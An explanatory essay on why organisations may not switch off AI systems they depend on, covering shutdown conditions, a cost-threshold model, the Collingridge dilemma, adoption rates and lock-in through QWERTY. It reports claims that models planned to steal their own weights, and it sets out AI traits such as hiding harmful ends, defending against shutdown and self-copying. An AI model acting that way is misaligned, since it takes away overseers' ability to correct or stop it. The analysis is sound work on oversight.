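# Why people may fail to switch off AI systems they depend on

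## What switching off a deployed AI system involves

People often respond to worries about artificial intelligence (AI) by saying that a system can just be unplugged if it becomes dangerous. Some critics argue that a capable enough AI might hide what it is doing, or copy itself to computers that its operators do not control. Others argue that operators may leave a system running because too much now depends on it, even if they have a working switch and good reason to use it. This second argument applies even to ordinary office software, because it does not assume that the AI is hostile or brilliant.

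In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Sourbut (2023) recounts hearing this question from officials at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Sourbut, who has worked as a software engineer, answers by explaining the mechanics of stopping a system. Research on corrigibility addresses the separate question of whether an AI would have a motive to resist. An AI is corrigible if it accepts, and does not obstruct, correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it.

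Dependence means that a person or organisation would lose something important if the system stopped. Lock-in means that leaving a technology is so difficult or expensive that users stay even when they would not choose it again. A town depends on its water supply, but it is not locked in, because it would choose the same supply again. A firm is locked in if it keeps an accounts package its staff dislike because ten years of records are in a format that no other software can read.

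### Pausing, substituting and withdrawing

Take a hospital that uses AI software to rank patients arriving in its emergency department by urgency. One Friday the nurses notice that the software is ranking elderly patients with chest pain too low. The hospital could do any of the following:

- Pause the software, which means stopping it temporarily in order to inspect it and possibly restart it. Nurses rank the patients themselves over the weekend while the supplier looks for the fault.
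- Substitute another AI system that does the same work, by installing a rival supplier's product.
- Withdraw fully, which means ending the use of AI for the task and doing it some other way, or not at all. Nurses go back to a written protocol for good.

People can easily mistake being able to pause an AI system, or replace it, for being able to work without AI permanently. A hospital that gets through a weekend on overtime has shown that it can pause its system, but not that it employs enough trained nurses to work that way all year. A hospital that changes supplier within a month no longer depends on one company, but it still depends on AI. If both products were trained on the same flawed patient records, the change may not remove the danger either.

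The fallback therefore differs from case to case, as it may consist of people, skills, procedures or other systems that can take over. The withdrawal cost also differs. It covers everything the hospital loses by stopping, including the system's benefits, the disruption and the expense of a replacement.

### Who is doing the switching off

What switching off involves also depends on who does it. A nurse who distrusts the ranking may be able to ignore it, and someone at home can close a chatbot account, but this ends only that person's use. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues against building superhuman AI, points out that the most powerful models run in corporate data centres, so turning off a phone does not affect them.

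A hospital can switch off an AI tool by ending its contract or disconnecting the software from its records. Everyone at the hospital then loses the tool at once, including the doctors who thought it worked well, while other hospitals can keep using it.

The developer of the underlying model can cut off all its customers at once, though it may know little about what many of them use the model for. It loses this power if it has published the model's parameters for download (known as releasing open weights), because it cannot recall the copies.

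A government usually doesn't run the AI system itself, so it has to order the developer, the data centre or the user to stop. It needs legal power over whichever one it orders, and an order may not bind anyone abroad. Two such orders were issued in 2026, both to withdraw Claude models, which are made by Anthropic.

### Five conditions for a successful shutdown

Whoever acts, a shutdown that actually removes a danger has to pass through roughly these steps:

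1. Someone notices the danger.
2. Someone judges that stopping is worth what it costs.
3. The people who have reached that judgement have the authority to stop the system, or can persuade those who do.
4. They have the technical means.
5. They keep the system off for as long as the danger lasts.

The "just unplug it" reply is about the fourth condition. But the conditions multiply. Write p₁ for the probability that someone notices, p₂ for the probability that they judge stopping worthwhile given that they have noticed, and so on, each conditional on the steps before it. Then

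P(successful shutdown) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If every term is 0.9, the product is about 0.59. If dependence lowers the second term to 0.3, the product falls to about 0.20, and making the switch perfectly reliable (p₄ = 1) raises it only to about 0.22. These numbers are invented, but they show why a better off switch may help very little when the main problem is people's unwillingness to use it.

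Dependence affects the second condition most directly, because it makes stopping more disruptive. It also affects the fifth. If the queue in the emergency department doubles by Monday, a manager may turn the software back on before the supplier has found the fault, so that the announced withdrawal becomes only a pause. Dependence may even affect the first condition, because people who cannot do without a system have a reason not to look very hard for problems.

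If Anyone Builds It claims that AI companies have kept models online after observing them, with some regularity, planning to steal their own weights. It says the companies explained away each incident by arguing that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too contrived to count. Companies also find it hard to turn off a source of revenue.

These dismissals suggest that companies kept their systems running for the money, but they do not establish it. Some of the companies' explanations may have been correct. A plan that a model produces in an artificial test can be weak evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use, and a company that investigates a warning and finds it baseless is right to leave the system running. It would be worse if a company accepted the warning and kept the system running for the money, but outsiders would see much the same series of dismissals in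 both cases.

### How the argument developed

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, described a machine that learns from a schoolmaster while a mechanic stands by. If the mechanic suspects that the machine has gone wrong, he can return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons, much like pausing a system and restarting it from a saved copy.

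At the end of the talk, Turing said he expected machine thinking, once started, to surpass human powers before long. The machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In another BBC talk that year, he said people might keep such machines subservient by cutting the power at chosen moments, but thought the species would still feel humbled. He did not explain how people who could still switch the machines off would lose control of them.

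In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputed the assumption that people can interfere with a machine at any time simply because they made it. His evidence was modest and came from checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. His main concern was speed, because people may eventually understand everything a machine does but understand it too late, like a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall.

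Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand because he does not sense the position of his body. An operator can likewise have full power to stop a machine but lack the information he needs to know that he should. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

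That owner would have stopped at once if he had known, so his only problem was with the first condition. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, described reluctance, or something close to it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once it can "no longer be factored out without fatally impairing the whole structure" (quoted in Carr, 2008, *Eliza's World*).

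Weizenbaum admitted that this was close to a tautology, but he thought it was a useful reminder that introducing computers into some human activities may be an irreversible commitment, even if nobody meant to make one. He also claimed that post-war society did not need the computer to survive. In his account, government and business adopted it without much criticism and reorganized themselves around it, which made it essential to the survival of the society that resulted. If he was right, society's present need for computers does not prove that it never had a choice about adopting them.

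Kevin Kelly, then editor-at-large of the magazine *Wired*, gave the best reply to Weizenbaum's passage, and Carr's essay includes both. Kelly copied out the passage with "computer" replaced by "printing", and it read just as well. Printing, writing and the alphabet all became indispensable and displaced older habits of mind, and Kelly thought people were better off for it. He therefore argued that being pervasive and irreversible is not, on its own, a reason to worry about a technology.

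Kelly is right that dependence is not in itself a harm, but his comparison with printing barely addresses the shutdown question. Losing the ability to stop printing did little harm because nobody has since had a strong reason to stop it. Losing the ability to stop an AI system would also do little harm if the system stayed safe, but it might do a great deal if the system did not. The disagreement is therefore about how likely people are to need the option, which we cannot estimate from Weizenbaum's near-tautology.

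Later writers included dependence in broader accounts of catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) cite Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), whose account covers organisational failure and competitive deployment as well as malicious use. They then describe a slow route to what they call permanent human disempowerment, in which people hand consequential decisions to AI and lose meaningful agency until they have no realistic way to restore it. Accumulated dependence can cause this without any single decisive incident.

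Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They do not estimate how likely disempowerment is, and they insist that each step needs its own evidence.

### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

Sourbut answered the officials with a list of six properties, which is not meant to be complete. A system can have each property to a greater or lesser degree, and enough of any one can make it very hard to stop. The properties match the five conditions above roughly as follows.

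| Property | Why stopping is hard | Comparisons | Conditions most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | Flash floods, pandemics | Noticing in time |
| Imperceptibility | People do not see its power or its harmful ends until late | Coups involving treachery, hidden reservoirs of disease | Noticing |
| Robustness | It has no single point of failure, so people must find and stop many parts | The internet, ant colonies | Technical means |
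| Dependence | Other valuable things rest on it, and stopping it damages them | Large banks, energy production, telecoms | Judgement, authority, keeping it off |
| Defence | It can react against people who try to stop it, or deter them | Militaries, large companies | Authority, technical means |
| Expansionism | It copies itself, spreads or grows | Invasive species, computer viruses | Technical means, keeping it off |

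Only dependence is wholly about the people around the system. Rapidity, imperceptibility, defence and expansionism mainly concern what the system can do, or what observers can detect of it. Robustness concerns both the system and the people around it. Engineers add backup machines and failover because customers need the service to stay up, so much of a system's robustness results from dependence. Defence also partly concerns people, since Sourbut includes public relations and legal protection under it, and a company can use both to protect a product that earns it money.

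The same essay appears on the forum LessWrong under the title *Un-unpluggability*, where one commenter placed the whole idea among stories in which an AI's capabilities outgrow its safety. A reply agreed that this was true of some active defences and many routes to replication, but not of dependence, robustness or the imperceptibility of harmful ends. For example, a fairly weak system can become hard to remove if enough people build on it.

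Sourbut argued that developers have a clear incentive to build in robustness, and more or less the same incentive towards rapidity and dependence as long as they compete for market share. An AI system might itself have reason to develop imperceptibility, defence and expansionism, which he thought more likely to arrive with a general AI that understands its own situation. He expected dependence to cause the most immediate trouble with the AI of 2023, with emotional attachment perhaps mattering as much as economic need.

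He argues that dependence works against a shutdown in two ways. It makes stopping less desirable, and it gives people some incentive to oppose a shutdown that would damage something they value, whether a livelihood or a mere comfort. So when the officials say "we" will unplug the system, he asks who "we" is. He thinks climate policy already shows how hard it is to agree, even though the danger there is relatively clear. Agreement should be harder to reach on AI, where the danger is less certain.

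A reader who commented on Sourbut's essay took this to its extreme, predicting that people would come to find switching off the systems unthinkable even if everyone said they agreed that the systems had a 1% chance of being turned towards human extinction. The commenter gave no evidence for this guess, but it is useful to consider because a 1% chance of extinction would outweigh almost any convenience. People who kept the systems running at that level of risk would have to be misjudging the stakes, failing to act together on a judgement they shared, or facing a shutdown that would itself be a catastrophe.

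## When stopping costs more than the expected harm

Stopping an AI system removes a possible harm, but it also causes some loss, and that loss may be greater than the expected harm. In the extreme case, the shutdown would itself be a catastrophe.

### The shutdown threshold

Write p for the probability that a system causes a serious harm, H for the size of that harm and C for the withdrawal cost. An organisation that leaves the system running loses pH on average. An organisation that withdraws it completely loses C for certain. Full withdrawal is therefore the better choice when

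pH > C, which is the same as p > C/H

The ratio C/H is the shutdown threshold, the probability of harm above which stopping is worth its cost.

Suppose a hospital uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency, and the software could cause a harm of 1,000 units. In the first months, nurses still rank patients by hand on some shifts, so withdrawing the software would cause a loss of only 20 on the same scale. Stopping is then worthwhile if the probability of the harm is above a threshold of 2%. A few years later, the hospital employs fewer nurses who can do the ranking and has planned its shifts around the software. Withdrawing it would now cause a loss of 300, which raises the threshold to 30%.

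Suppose a credible warning then puts the probability of the harm at 10%, which makes the expected harm 100. The hospital should withdraw the software if the warning comes in the first months, but if the same warning about the same software comes a few years later, withdrawal costs three times what it is expected to save. All the numbers in the hospital example are made up for illustration.

The cost of switching off an AI system rises partly because other systems come to rely on it and partly because people lose the skill to work without it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for how states should handle very advanced AI, expect this to happen to whole economies. They compare AI with the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense cost, and think the cost of switching AI off will keep growing as people's livelihoods come to depend on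 it.

But the threshold depends on the ratio of C to H, and H may grow too. If the software spreads to every hospital in the region, the same fault can hurt many more patients. If H had risen from 1,000 to 15,000 while C rose from 20 to 300, the threshold would still be 2%. A rising withdrawal cost therefore makes people less ready to stop only if it grows proportionally faster than the harm the system could do.

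We can also use the formula to work out what a stated risk threshold implies. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that scientists on the Manhattan Project feared the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, so the test went ahead. If Compton had used this formula, his limit would mean that he considered losing the atmosphere about 330,000 times as bad as giving up the test.

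The same paper warns that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. By the same arithmetic, this would mean they consider falling behind at least a tenth as bad as losing control. The paper recommends that governments stay near Compton's limit. Compton's decision was easier in one respect, because nobody yet depended on the bomb.

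The formula takes several things for granted:

- Someone can put the harm and the cost on one scale, although the harm may be deaths and the cost may be longer queues.
- The decision-maker is neutral about risk, so a 10% chance of losing 1,000 counts the same as losing 100 for certain. An organisation that a loss of 1,000 would destroy should stop well below the threshold.
- The same people bear the harm and the cost. If the harm falls on others, the threshold that suits the organisation will be too high for them.
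- Stopping removes the whole danger and creates no greater one. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the simple off-switch argument relies on this too. If withdrawal removed only half the danger, the threshold would double, to 60% in the later case.

The last assumption matters most for substitution. A rival product that shares some of the software's flaws might cost the hospital 40 to install but remove only half the expected harm. The hospital would then expect to lose 40 + 0.5 × 100 = 90, hardly better than the 100 it expects to lose by doing nothing.

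### Pausing to find out

So far the hospital has had to act on a probability. Suppose instead that it can pause the software for a weekend at a cost of 15, and that inspecting it will reveal for certain whether the danger is real. If it is, the hospital withdraws the software for good. If it isn't, the hospital restarts it and loses nothing more. With a 10% warning, the expected losses are:

| What the hospital does | If withdrawal costs 20 | If withdrawal costs 300 |
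|---|---|---|
| Continues | 100 | 100 |
| Withdraws at once | 20 | 300 |
| Pauses, then withdraws only if the danger is real | 15 + 0.1 × 20 = 17 | 15 + 0.1 × 300 = 45 |

Pausing is the best choice in both columns, but it helps the dependent hospital far more, cutting its expected loss from 100 to 45. The hospital that could leave easily reduces its expected loss by only 3 if it pauses before withdrawing.

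A pause also becomes worthwhile at a much lower probability than withdrawal. The dependent hospital, with C at 300, needs a probability of 30% to justify withdrawing immediately. Pausing beats continuing when 15 + 300p is less than 1,000p, which means when p is above 15/700, or about 2.1%. So a system may well be too important to withdraw, as its managers say, and still be worth pausing for a weekend.

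This works only if pauses do little harm, and dependence can make them more harmful too. If the hospital has so few trained nurses left that a weekend without the software causes a loss of 80, pausing leads to a total loss of 80 + 30 = 110, and the hospital does better to keep using the software.

Inspections also miss problems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a medical example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its training inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody can know at the time a prediction would be useful. The tool would probably have passed if someone had spent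 a weekend repeating the original tests.

If an inspection catches only half of real dangers and never raises a false alarm, the expected loss from pausing is 15 + 0.05 × 300 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 80, which is still lower than the expected loss from continuing. If the inspection catches fewer than about 21% of real dangers, continuing has the lower expected loss.

Inspection can't reduce some kinds of uncertainty. The same essay contrasts the risk of an asteroid impact with the risk of nuclear war. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. An analyst's 10% estimate of the risk of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation is unlikely to change that. A pause is useful for dangers like the asteroid, such as a fault already in the software, but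 much less useful if the danger depends on what users or attackers will do next year.

The hospital must also be willing to withdraw the software if the inspection finds a danger. If it would restart the software whatever the inspectors report, it spends 15 and still faces the expected harm of 100.

### Staying on by choice and staying on by mistake

Suppose the dependent hospital is warned of a 10% chance of harm and leaves the software running. It may have calculated that withdrawing the software would cost 300 to avoid an expected harm of 100, and found no low-cost way to pause it. In that case, leaving it running is the better choice even if the harm happens, as it will one time in ten.

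The hospital may instead leave the software on by mistake. Its managers may underestimate the danger, or add the money they spent installing the software, which they cannot recover, to the cost of withdrawal. They may compare continuing only with full withdrawal and never consider a pause, which costs 55 in the example. They may also make a sound decision but fail to revisit it. If later evidence raises the probability of harm from 10% to 40%, the expected harm becomes 400, and withdrawal at a cost of 300 becomes worthwhile.

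Both hospitals look the same from outside, but they need different help. Better monitoring and a more careful decision would correct a hospital's mistakes, but they wouldn't help one that has calculated correctly, because its problem is the withdrawal cost itself. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation in this position, which still has legal authority over a system and physical access to it but finds intervention hard because it has no workable alternative. They suggest independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for changing over. If these cut the hospital's withdrawal cost from 300 to 80, a 10% warning would again justify stopping.

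If leaving the software on is now the better choice, any mistake the hospital made came earlier, when it let its withdrawal cost rise. Ignoring pauses, the dependent hospital loses 100 because of the warning, 80 more than it would have lost in the first months, before it became dependent.

That does not prove the hospital was wrong to become dependent, because nobody knew then that a warning would come. If the chance of such a warning was one in four, the expected loss from becoming dependent was 20. The hospital was right to accept that loss if the faster treatment and lower costs from relying fully on the software were worth more than 20.

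An organisation may never weigh this bargain as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose control of AI through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions, each of which saves time or money. Fourteen decisions that each add 20 to the withdrawal cost would raise it from 20 to 300. If the managers who approve each decision look only at what it saves, the hospital can end up with a threshold of 30% without anyone having decided on it.

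### Acting before the effects are known

Warnings tend to come late, when a technology has become hard to give up. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become slow and expensive.

In the hospital, the two halves of the dilemma are connected because using the software both reveals its fault and makes the hospital depend on it. Nurses may need to see thousands of patients before they notice that the software ranks elderly people with chest pain too low. Seeing that many patients takes months, and in those months the hospital rearranges its work around the software.

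One response is to restrict technologies early, when that seems likely to do little harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue against relying on this. They recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because it would help criminals communicate in secret. The government imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

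This case challenges the view that acting early sacrifices little. An official estimating the cost of restricting encryption could easily have left out the benefits of services that barely existed then. The early withdrawal cost of 20 in the hospital example may be too low for the same reason.

Collingridge recommended small steps rather than blanket precaution. He wanted people to introduce technologies gradually, spread decisions among many people, and keep designs flexible enough to change, so that they could learn quickly and their mistakes would do little harm.

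There is an economic argument for giving something up to keep this flexibility. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when the development could never be undone. They showed that if better information is going to arrive, preserving the area has extra value, even for an owner who isn't averse to risk, because he can still act on what he learns. Economists call this extra value an option value (Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value).

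Suppose the hospital has had no warning and puts the chance of the harm at only 1%. The expected harm is 10, which is below even the early withdrawal cost of 20, so on present evidence the hospital will keep the software. It can still be worth paying nurses to stay in practice at ranking patients by hand. Suppose next year's records will show whether the software is dangerous, before it has done the harm. If it is dangerous, withdrawing it will cost 20 with practised nurses and 300 without them. Keeping the nurses in practice therefore has a 1% chance of saving 280, which makes it worth 2.8 today. Ending the practice sessions to save 2 would be a mistake, even though nothing yet suggests that the software is dangerous.

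The option is worth nothing if the evidence never comes, or comes only when the harm does. Keeping it can also have drawbacks beyond the nurses' wages. If the hospital delays the software to keep the option, some patients miss out on better treatment. A firm that holds back while its rivals adopt AI may go out of business, which is also hard to reverse.

### Whether AI spreads slowly enough to correct

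The Collingridge dilemma is less troubling if a technology spreads slowly, because people then have time to find evidence of harm while the technology is still easy to withdraw. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread this slowly. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. They argue that major economic and social effects will take decades because each stage has its own speed limits.

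The main historical comparison is with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and organised workers.

They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old techniques. They also argue that a system has to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down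 and redesign it long before it controlled anything important.

Early failures happen when C, and therefore the threshold for shutdown, is low, so people act on them. This argument works well for faults that show up on minor tasks. It works less well for faults that appear only at scale or in unusual patients, since a system with such a fault could pass every early trial and still become hard to remove.

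Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out faster adoption, and they accept that regulators could be too late if it were rapid enough. They had seen no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks when they wrote, but they call the adoption rate a key metric to track. They also acknowledge that regulation is slow enough to be a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now.

Observers already disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* says AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in September 2025 that such comparisons count curious early users. Social networks start slowly because they are of little use until other people join, and Netflix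 began with a limited catalogue and a subscription fee.

They prefer to ask how much people use AI and what for. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but it counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

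More recent figures partly support both sides. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of individuals in the United States were using generative AI by May 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited 40% of adults for August 2024. The two figures may come from different surveys, but growth this large in less than two years is hard to call slow.

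People use AI tools much less intensively than the headline figure suggests. In surveys, nearly 90% of users said they used the tools every week, but only about a quarter, or roughly 15% of all individuals, said they used them every day. Two surveys of use at work show a continued rise towards 50%, while another shows a fall.

The lab also has forecasts from senior executives in seven countries, made between May and July 2026. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to start using AI over the next three years. Firms in most of the countries expected to use less generative AI, and American, British and German firms expected the largest decreases. Executives who forecast a decrease presumably believe their firms can manage with less, which is modest evidence against widespread lock-in. But they may be wrong, since few of them will have tried it.

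These figures support the slow-diffusion reply for daily use, but not for the number of people who have taken up AI. They are a weak test of whether people could still stop, because they count users, while the threshold depends on what those users would lose. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day could give it up easily, but a firm with a single AI system built deep into its payroll system might not. The lab notes that its surveys of individuals may also miss AI embedded in other software, and people may be slow to notice that they depend on a tool they don't know they are using.

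Slow diffusion does not protect against every kind of harm. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that slow diffusion supports their view of the labour market, but they base their argument about misuse on other grounds. An attacker who wants to use AI for hacking can start at once, without waiting for a large organisation to change how it works. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, also objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and still differ in kind from those of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their newsletter that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly.

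Slow adoption gives people time to correct mistakes, but whatever makes a technology slow to adopt can also make it hard to abandon. Factory owners who had spent decades rebuilding around electric production lines could not easily have returned to steam. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous costs of failing to modernise it. They offer this as a reason to expect slow adoption of AI, but it also shows that institutions can be slow to give up a technology they already use.

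## How adoption makes a system expensive to replace

A hospital that uses AI software to rank patients can make the software harder to give up through its own decisions, such as employing fewer nurses who know how to rank patients themselves. Other organizations' decisions can have the same effect. If most hospitals buy the same software, equipment makers build monitors that feed data into it, colleges teach it, and new nurses arrive already knowing how to use it. Each hospital then has more to lose by giving it up, even if it has changed nothing itself.

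Economists say a technology has increasing returns to adoption when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. Increasing returns are a common cause of path dependence, in which early and sometimes accidental choices shape which options remain attractive later.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes a market in which people choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In the simplest version, half the people start out preferring technology A and half prefer technology B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

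Suppose that people who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 8, that people who prefer B value them the other way round, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. Write a and b for the numbers who have already adopted A and B. At first everyone takes their own favourite. But someone who prefers B will choose A if

8 + 0.5a > 10 + 0.5b, which is the same as a − b > 4

Once A is five adopters ahead, every new adopter chooses A, including those who would otherwise prefer B. Each choice widens the lead, so B never gains another adopter. The reverse happens if B gets five ahead first.

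Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. One technology gets five ahead after 25 arrivals on average. Both start with an equal chance of taking the whole market, but if the first three people happen to prefer A, its chance rises to 80%.

Lock-in takes much longer when increasing returns are weaker. *Path Dependence*, a survey by the economic historian Puffert, gives a version of Arthur's table in which each adopter adds only 0.1 to a technology's payoff. A technology then needs a lead of more than 20 adopters to lock in, which takes 441 arrivals on average.

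Reversing the outcome also gets harder with time. When A is five ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose it. After another 100 people have adopted A, the subsidy would have to exceed 50.5. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), concludes that small taxes and subsidies have no effect once a market has locked in, but a large enough subsidy to the losing technology could drive out the winner.

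None of this happens if wider adoption makes a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. Arthur expected technologies like this to share a market in fairly predictable proportions.

The market can also settle on the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, everyone has the same preferences. A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 0.3. B would be more valuable than A after 30 adoptions, and after 90 it would be worth 31 against 19 for A. But the first person chooses A, which is worth more at first, and so does everyone afterwards.

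Liebowitz and Margolis, two economists who became the main critics of this work, object in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that the people in this example are oddly passive. If adopters could see the whole table, they would expect B to become better and might choose it from the start. An owner of B could also pay the first adopters to take it and recover the money from later ones. Arthur had assumed that nobody owned either technology and that people looked only at current values. Both assumptions fit some technologies better than others, and with AI it matters a good deal which choice people are making.

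### Where the cost of leaving comes from

Arthur's model uses a single number to represent everything that makes a popular technology more valuable, but in practice several things make such a technology expensive to replace.

A technology has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro published an influential analysis of these effects in 1985. The usual example is the telephone, which is useful only if other people have one. Arthur's example was an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may choose either side of the road. Once enough drivers keep to the left, the only sensible choice for the rest is to do the same, even if they would have preferred the right.

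Switching costs are what a user has to spend to change systems, such as the time it takes to retrain staff or move records into a new format. Unlike network effects, they would remain even if everyone agreed to change on the same day. All the drivers on an island could switch sides of the road overnight, but typists in an office who changed keyboard layouts together would still have to learn the new one.

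Organisations also make complementary investments, which are things they build or buy to work with a particular technology. A firm that adopts an AI model may make several of these:

- prompts, which are the written instructions that get the model to do a task properly
- integrations, the software that connects the model to the firm's records and other programs
- certifications, if a regulator or customer requires proof that the system is safe
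- redesigned jobs, in which staff check or use the model's work instead of doing the task themselves.

Complementary investments can keep a technology in place for much longer than any of its parts last. Puffert gives the example of the standard railway gauge, the distance of 4 feet 8½ inches between the rails. The engineer George Stephenson used it on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for the early railways. None of the track or rolling stock from then is still in use, but track and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has had to fit the parts that remained. Many railway engineers today would choose a wider gauge if they were starting again, but they do not think the gain would justify converting existing railways.

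An organisation built around AI could be in much the same position. It might replace its software, contracts and staff within ten years, yet never be able to change them all at once.

### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The best-known case of lock-in is the standard keyboard, called QWERTY after its first six letters. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to a typewriter that Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, began developing in the 1860s. The metal bars that printed its letters tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming. The arms manufacturer Remington took over production in 1873.

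At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States. Rivals soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Some offered a layout with the letters DHIATENSOR in the main row, enough to spell more than 70% of English words. But between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began offering QWERTY as well.

David's explanation was touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was first learned on Remington's layout. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that most offices had. As more people trained, retraining typists became more expensive, while better engineering made it cheaper to change the machines. Manufacturers therefore built machines with the layout typists already knew.

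David also argued that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented a layout meant to be faster. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that typists who switched to it would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. If this was true, millions of people were still using a worse keyboard even though retraining would soon have paid for itself.

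Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence for this view. In *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in Reason magazine, they described getting a copy of the Navy study from an organisation called Dvorak International after several libraries and archives failed to produce one.

The study was poor, partly because it calculated its two groups' gains differently. Fourteen Navy typists went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours on Dvorak keyboards, a gain of 75%, while 18 typists who had extra training on QWERTY gained only 28%. The Dvorak gain was the difference between the first test and the last, while the QWERTY gain was the difference between the average of the first four tests and the average of the last four, which hides some of the improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis worked out that averaging the early tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY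 gain by almost half. They also found a report that Dvorak, who owned the patent and was then a Navy officer, had run the experiment himself.

The General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, commissioned a more careful test from Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University. Ten typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. Strong advised the government to spend its money on more QWERTY training, and in 1956 the agency decided to keep QWERTY (Library of Congress, 2023).

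Two groups of ten typists is a small sample, but other studies found similar retraining times. In a 1973 study at Western Electric, six typists spent 104 hours on Dvorak keyboards and ended up 2.6% faster than before. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists reached up to 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours.

Researchers still disagree about whether QWERTY is worse. Liebowitz and Margolis cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2% to 6%. According to Puffert, the ergonomics expert Donald Norman put it at about 10%. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, called the belief that QWERTY is less efficient a misconception.

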